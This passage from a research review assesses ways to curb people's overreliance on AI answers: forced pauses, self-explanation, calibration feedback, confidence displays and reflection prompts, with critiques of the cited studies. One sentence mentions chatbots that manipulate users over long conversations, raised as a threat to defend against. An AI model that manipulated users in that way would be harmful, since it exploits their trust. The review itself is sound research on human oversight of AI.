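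If the double curse holds, remedies that add no knowledge should help people who could have checked an answer but didn't. They should mainly lead people who couldn't have checked it to suspend judgement more often. The effect of money and feedback on people's answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles fits the first prediction, because many of the wrong answers were easy to check. The second is harder to test, since most trials require people to answer every question.

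A remedy can also look successful just because it makes people suspicious of AI answers in general, so a trial has to count how many right answers they reject as well as how many wrong ones.

### Pausing before the AI's answer

In medicine and aviation, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who might otherwise act on a first impression. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces forced pauses in AI tools to these practices. The best-known trial with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. On a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, as it might by suggesting a replacement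 for the broccoli instead of the rice. Anyone who knows a little about food could notice such a mistake by looking at the photograph.

Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. These three pauses had similar effects, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a pause |
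|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses made people 16 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. They also seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. People did become more selective, since their accuracy rose far more on wrong suggestions than it fell on right ones. But even after a pause, people given a wrong suggestion were much less accurate than people without AI, so many still accepted errors they could probably have caught.

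People rated the tool as more complex when it made them pause (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The versions they did best with when the AI was wrong were the ones they liked and trusted least, so companies have little reason to add pauses.

Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't, but did not compare people who knew more and less about nutrition. They conclude that the pauses mostly helped those who enjoy thinking, which their results only partly support. When the AI was wrong, pauses raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in that group and from 9% to 26% in the other. The benefits differed more when people also had to choose the best replacement. The share who succeeded rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others. The researchers suggest using pauses only on the few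 answers where they are likely to help, but did not test this.

Pauses have worked less well on other tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people took part in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce the influence of an AI's recommendations on these judgements. The double curse would explain this, because thinking for longer gives people no way to check a forecast, whereas looking again at a plate can reveal the rice. But the tasks also differed in many other ways. The paper also proposes forced pauses as a defence against chatbots that manipulate people over a long conversation, though its researchers knew of no test of this.

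A much longer pause would make students work on a problem before they can use AI. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) asked 105 students to read three short texts about social media and answer questions on them. One group could use a chatbot throughout, another could not use it, and a third could use it only when a program allowed it, typically after the student had struggled for a while. Everyone later answered more questions without AI, eight of which counted, and said whether they thought each answer was right.

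| | AI always available | AI delayed | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Own answers judged correctly, out of 8 | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Overestimation | 1.28 | 0.92 | 1.34 |

Students with delayed access judged more of their own answers correctly than students with constant access, but most of this gap could come from their higher scores. Students tended to think they were right, so those who were right more often would have judged more answers correctly even if they couldn't tell which ones were wrong. Based on the averages, if each group had assigned its "right" and "wrong" judgments at random, students with delayed access would still have judged about 4.6 answers correctly and those with constant access about 4.0.

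The delay did no better than withholding AI altogether, though the abstract describes it as an improvement on both alternatives. In the delayed group, 43% of students never used the chatbot, because the program didn't allow it or they chose not to. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of 8 to 21 students to the same condition, so a good or bad session could have affected the comparison. The results support keeping AI away from students while they read, but provide little evidence about whether a pause helps people spot an AI's mistakes.

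### Explaining an answer in one's own words

People rate their understanding lower after they try to explain how something works, as Rozenblit and Keil found with zips and can openers. A chatbot could use this effect by asking a user to explain its answer back before she relies on it. A user who had only skimmed the answer would probably discover that she couldn't explain it.

But a person can explain an answer well and still not know that it is wrong. The café owner could say in her own words that card holders buy six coffees and other customers two, so the card triples sales. She would have understood the chatbot's reasoning without noticing its mistake. Explaining an answer back should therefore expose gaps in understanding more reliably than errors in the answer itself, and doing it fluently could even make her more confident.

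Asking people to argue against an answer deals with this problem more directly. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on people's own answers. In one experiment, 241 people used short profiles to judge, without AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group had to write down which details pointed to the opposite answer and the most likely reason they could be wrong. A second bet coins on their answers. A third first practised on 20 additional profiles, with feedback after each one on whether they were right and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. A fourth had no help.

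All three forms of help made people more accurate than those without help, but only arguing the opposite and practising with feedback improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Arguing the opposite was the most mentally demanding, and people tended to like it less. The two better-calibrated groups rated their own confidence as less appropriate than people without help did, so asking users whether their confidence seems right would be a poor way to find out who needs help.

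Participants in this experiment judged profiles that require little special knowledge, so arguing the opposite may have prompted them to use information they already had. A novice could probably think of fewer objections to an answer about chemistry. The chatbot could ask some of the questions itself. This would do more than a general request to reflect, because a good question can direct the novice to the flawed step.

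### Estimating a score and then learning the real one

Feedback on self-estimates is an obvious remedy for people who overrate themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He et al., 2023) tested it with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. Everyone then did four practice questions, but only half of them were shown the right answers and told why their own choices had been wrong. They all then answered six more questions and estimated their score again. The AI was right about four of the six questions in each set.

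Among people who had misjudged their first score and then got feedback, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But their estimates were likely to improve on average even without feedback, because the researchers had excluded everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

Their scores changed in a similarly suspicious way.

| First estimate | People | Right answers, first six questions | Right answers, second six questions |
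|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |

He and colleagues conclude that the feedback helped people who had overestimated themselves and harmed those who had underestimated themselves. But both groups' scores moved towards the overall average of 57%, and regression to the mean would produce this pattern by itself. People who are unusually lucky in the first round are more likely to underestimate their score, and they tend to score lower in the next. Across all participants, there was no significant difference between those who received feedback and those who didn't, either in accuracy on the second set of questions or in how they used the AI's advice.

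In the same experiment, when the AI's answer differed from theirs, people who had overestimated their first score switched to it 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had estimated correctly. The overestimators often kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right, which complicates the usual worry that overconfident people believe whatever an AI tells them. Lowering their self-confidence might therefore help mainly by making them accept more advice.

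Ma and colleagues found something similar when they combined their practice feedback with an AI. In their final experiment, 117 people judged incomes, saw the answer and confidence of an AI that was right 75% of the time, and then made a final decision. Those who had practised with feedback were better calibrated and less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but not significantly less likely to when it was wrong.

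This seems to be because they more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Doing so reduced their errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide. When the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, they made more errors than people who had not practised. Their 20 practice questions also came with the right answers, so they may simply have learned more about incomes. Before seeing the AI's advice, they were already more accurate (78%) than the group without practice.

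Fernandes and colleagues offered extra money for accurate score estimates in their second study, and people still overestimated their scores by almost four questions. Money can make people try harder to judge their scores, but unlike feedback, it gives them no new evidence about which answers were right. To provide that feedback in ordinary use, someone would first have to know the right answers.

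### Showing how sure the AI is

A novice who can't judge an answer might still benefit from knowing the AI's confidence in it. Researchers can measure this confidence using the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's confidence with people's estimates of how likely its answers were to be right. People's estimates were less accurate than the model's confidence, and they were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The model's ordinary explanations had not conveyed its uncertainty.

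The remedy is to match the wording to the model's confidence, so that the explanation sounds doubtful when the model is unsure. This reduced excessive trust by bringing people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy, and it also improved their sensitivity, as measured by AUC. The researchers selected suitably worded explanations from their earlier experiment, so the result shows what such wording could achieve rather than how people would use a chatbot that always used it.

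*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment on how informative an AI's confidence needs to be. Its 110 participants made decisions before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers kept the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| AUC of the AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
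| 0.5 | 57% | 67% |
| 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 53% | 78% |

With the most informative confidence ratings, people did considerably better than the AI alone, even though they had started at only 53%. They could tell when to rely on the AI without being able to judge its answers. Novices are therefore less helpless than the detection claim implies, but this result depends entirely on the AI's ability to monitor itself.

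*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published results on factual questions, in which the AUC of real models' confidence was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, well below 0.99. Going by the table, confidence displays of that quality would add only a few percentage points. The same paper calculates that a model with an error rate of 25% would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut that rate to 5%.

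The way a tool displays uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking the uncertainty of individual words, of the relations between statements, and of the whole answer:

- Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but they became no better at finding its errors.
- Marking relations made people less confident in their final answers. It also led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.
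- Marking the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final answers too.

Showing people where to check an answer can thus make them check it less. Participants may have taken the word-level markings as evidence that the unmarked words were reliable, though the experiment doesn't establish why agreement rose.

Other trials have found that uncertainty displays mainly change how much people trust the AI. In the first experiment by Ma and colleagues, 94 people judged incomes with an AI's advice. Seeing the AI's confidence made them less likely to err when the AI was wrong but more likely to err when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not improve. In the trial with photographs of meals, a notice that appeared when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes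 from earlier studies that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people decide when to rely on an AI.

### Explaining how the AI reached its answer

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations made them less likely to accept wrong AI answers only when checking the explanation was easier than solving the problem. The bat-and-ball puzzle meets this condition because anyone can check the chatbot's sum. The case of the man's sore calf doesn't, because he needs medical knowledge to judge the chatbot's reasons.

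In other trials, explanations have often made no difference. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people judged a person's income or the chance that an offender would commit another crime, using an AI's predictions and a language model's analyses of them. The analyses changed neither people's accuracy nor how often they followed right or wrong predictions. In the logic experiment by He and colleagues, some people got explanations in the form of highlighted passages, and these did not improve their accuracy or self-estimates.

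Explanations can make people feel that they understand more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding of charts that show how an AI works, with and without an explanation by a language model. With the explanation, they rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on average and their trust about 0.26 points higher, though about a quarter felt they understood less. These are ratings, not test results, so the increase in rated understanding could reflect real understanding or the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described.

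Links to sources can similarly both help and mislead readers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support. Readers can check a source, but they may take its presence as proof that someone already has.

Explanations helped more in *Knowing (not) to know*, where experts could delegate their predictions to an AI. They improved the experts' calibration and, to some extent, made their confidence a better guide to when they performed well. The experts also delegated more often and chose better when to delegate. Delegating here is close to suspending judgement, because the expert recognises that the AI should make the prediction instead.

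These benefits appeared only when the explanations showed the experts that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, as Koch's theory predicts. Seeing the difference seems to have helped by making the experts less confident, sometimes even when they were performing well. No novices took part, and a novice might have no reasoning of her own to compare with the AI's. She could learn that the AI uses the length of a flight to assess leg pain, but this would not surprise her if she did not know which factors it should use.

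### Tools that ask people to plan and reflect

Several recent tools are designed to support metacognition throughout a task instead of adding a warning to the answer. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested one with 297 people who wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, half of them used an interface that prompted them to specify their goals and divide the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft.

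People whose interface asked them questions wrote better briefs, and they kept this advantage on the second brief, when the questions were gone. They also gave the AI clearer instructions and seem to have remembered more about the topics three days later. But they found the work more demanding and the AI less helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings would probably have removed the questions.

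The trial did not test whether anyone noticed errors. Planning could help the café owner decide that she wants to know how the card affects sales, but the interface would have to do more to get her to ask what customers bought before they had the card. According to *AI Watchdog*, an experimental tool that divided data analysis into smaller goals and listed its assumptions made people better at checking the results. Unlike a reminder to reflect, such a list could give her some of the knowledge she lacks, by showing her that the analysis assumes card holders and other customers were alike to begin with.

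Reminders to reflect can even raise confidence. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people to research either whether to ban social media for children under 16 or whether to allow music during school exams, using a chatbot that linked to its sources. Half of the participants saw messages every few minutes suggesting, for example, that they open a source or consider another point of view. An earlier study had found benefits from similar messages, but in that study researchers watched each search and sent the messages by hand.

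People who saw the automatic messages ended up more confident in their opinions. They also searched more broadly, mainly on the music question, where they typed an average of 9.3 queries instead of 6.0. They opened hardly any more sources on that question (an average of 2.8 instead of 2.5). The researchers kept the results of their knowledge test for a later analysis, so it isn't clear whether the extra confidence was justified. They propose spacing the messages according to what each person is doing and phasing them out as that person learns, which this version of the tool did not do.

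*Designing Against Deskilling* is unusual in testing how a remedy affects both people's behaviour and their self-monitoring. People practised fractions with an AI assistant, and some saw a short message after each exercise. The message described how much of the work they had left to the assistant and what that meant for their practice, then suggested something to pay attention to next, without telling them to use the assistant less.

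People who got these messages asked for complete answers on about 12% of the exercises, compared with about 16% for other AI users. The messages seem to have worked by breaking a habit. After asking for one complete answer, people asked for another on the next exercise 56% of the time with the messages and 70% without them. On the later test without AI, people who had seen the messages got about 66% of the questions right, compared with about 60% for other AI users. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that both differences were barely statistically significant, and that they reached significance because the researchers tested for an effect in only one direction.

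An alternative remedy gave people fewer points for right answers the more help they asked the assistant for. It made them consult the assistant less, but it did not significantly reduce their requests for complete answers or improve their test scores. People felt the exercises took less effort with the messages than with this points system. The researchers found no sign that the messages worked better for people who were more confident or who enjoyed thinking more.

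Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their scores or in AUC, so people changed how they used the AI without becoming measurably better judges of their own work. Their scores improved, but only to the level of people who had practised without AI, who got 65% of the questions right.
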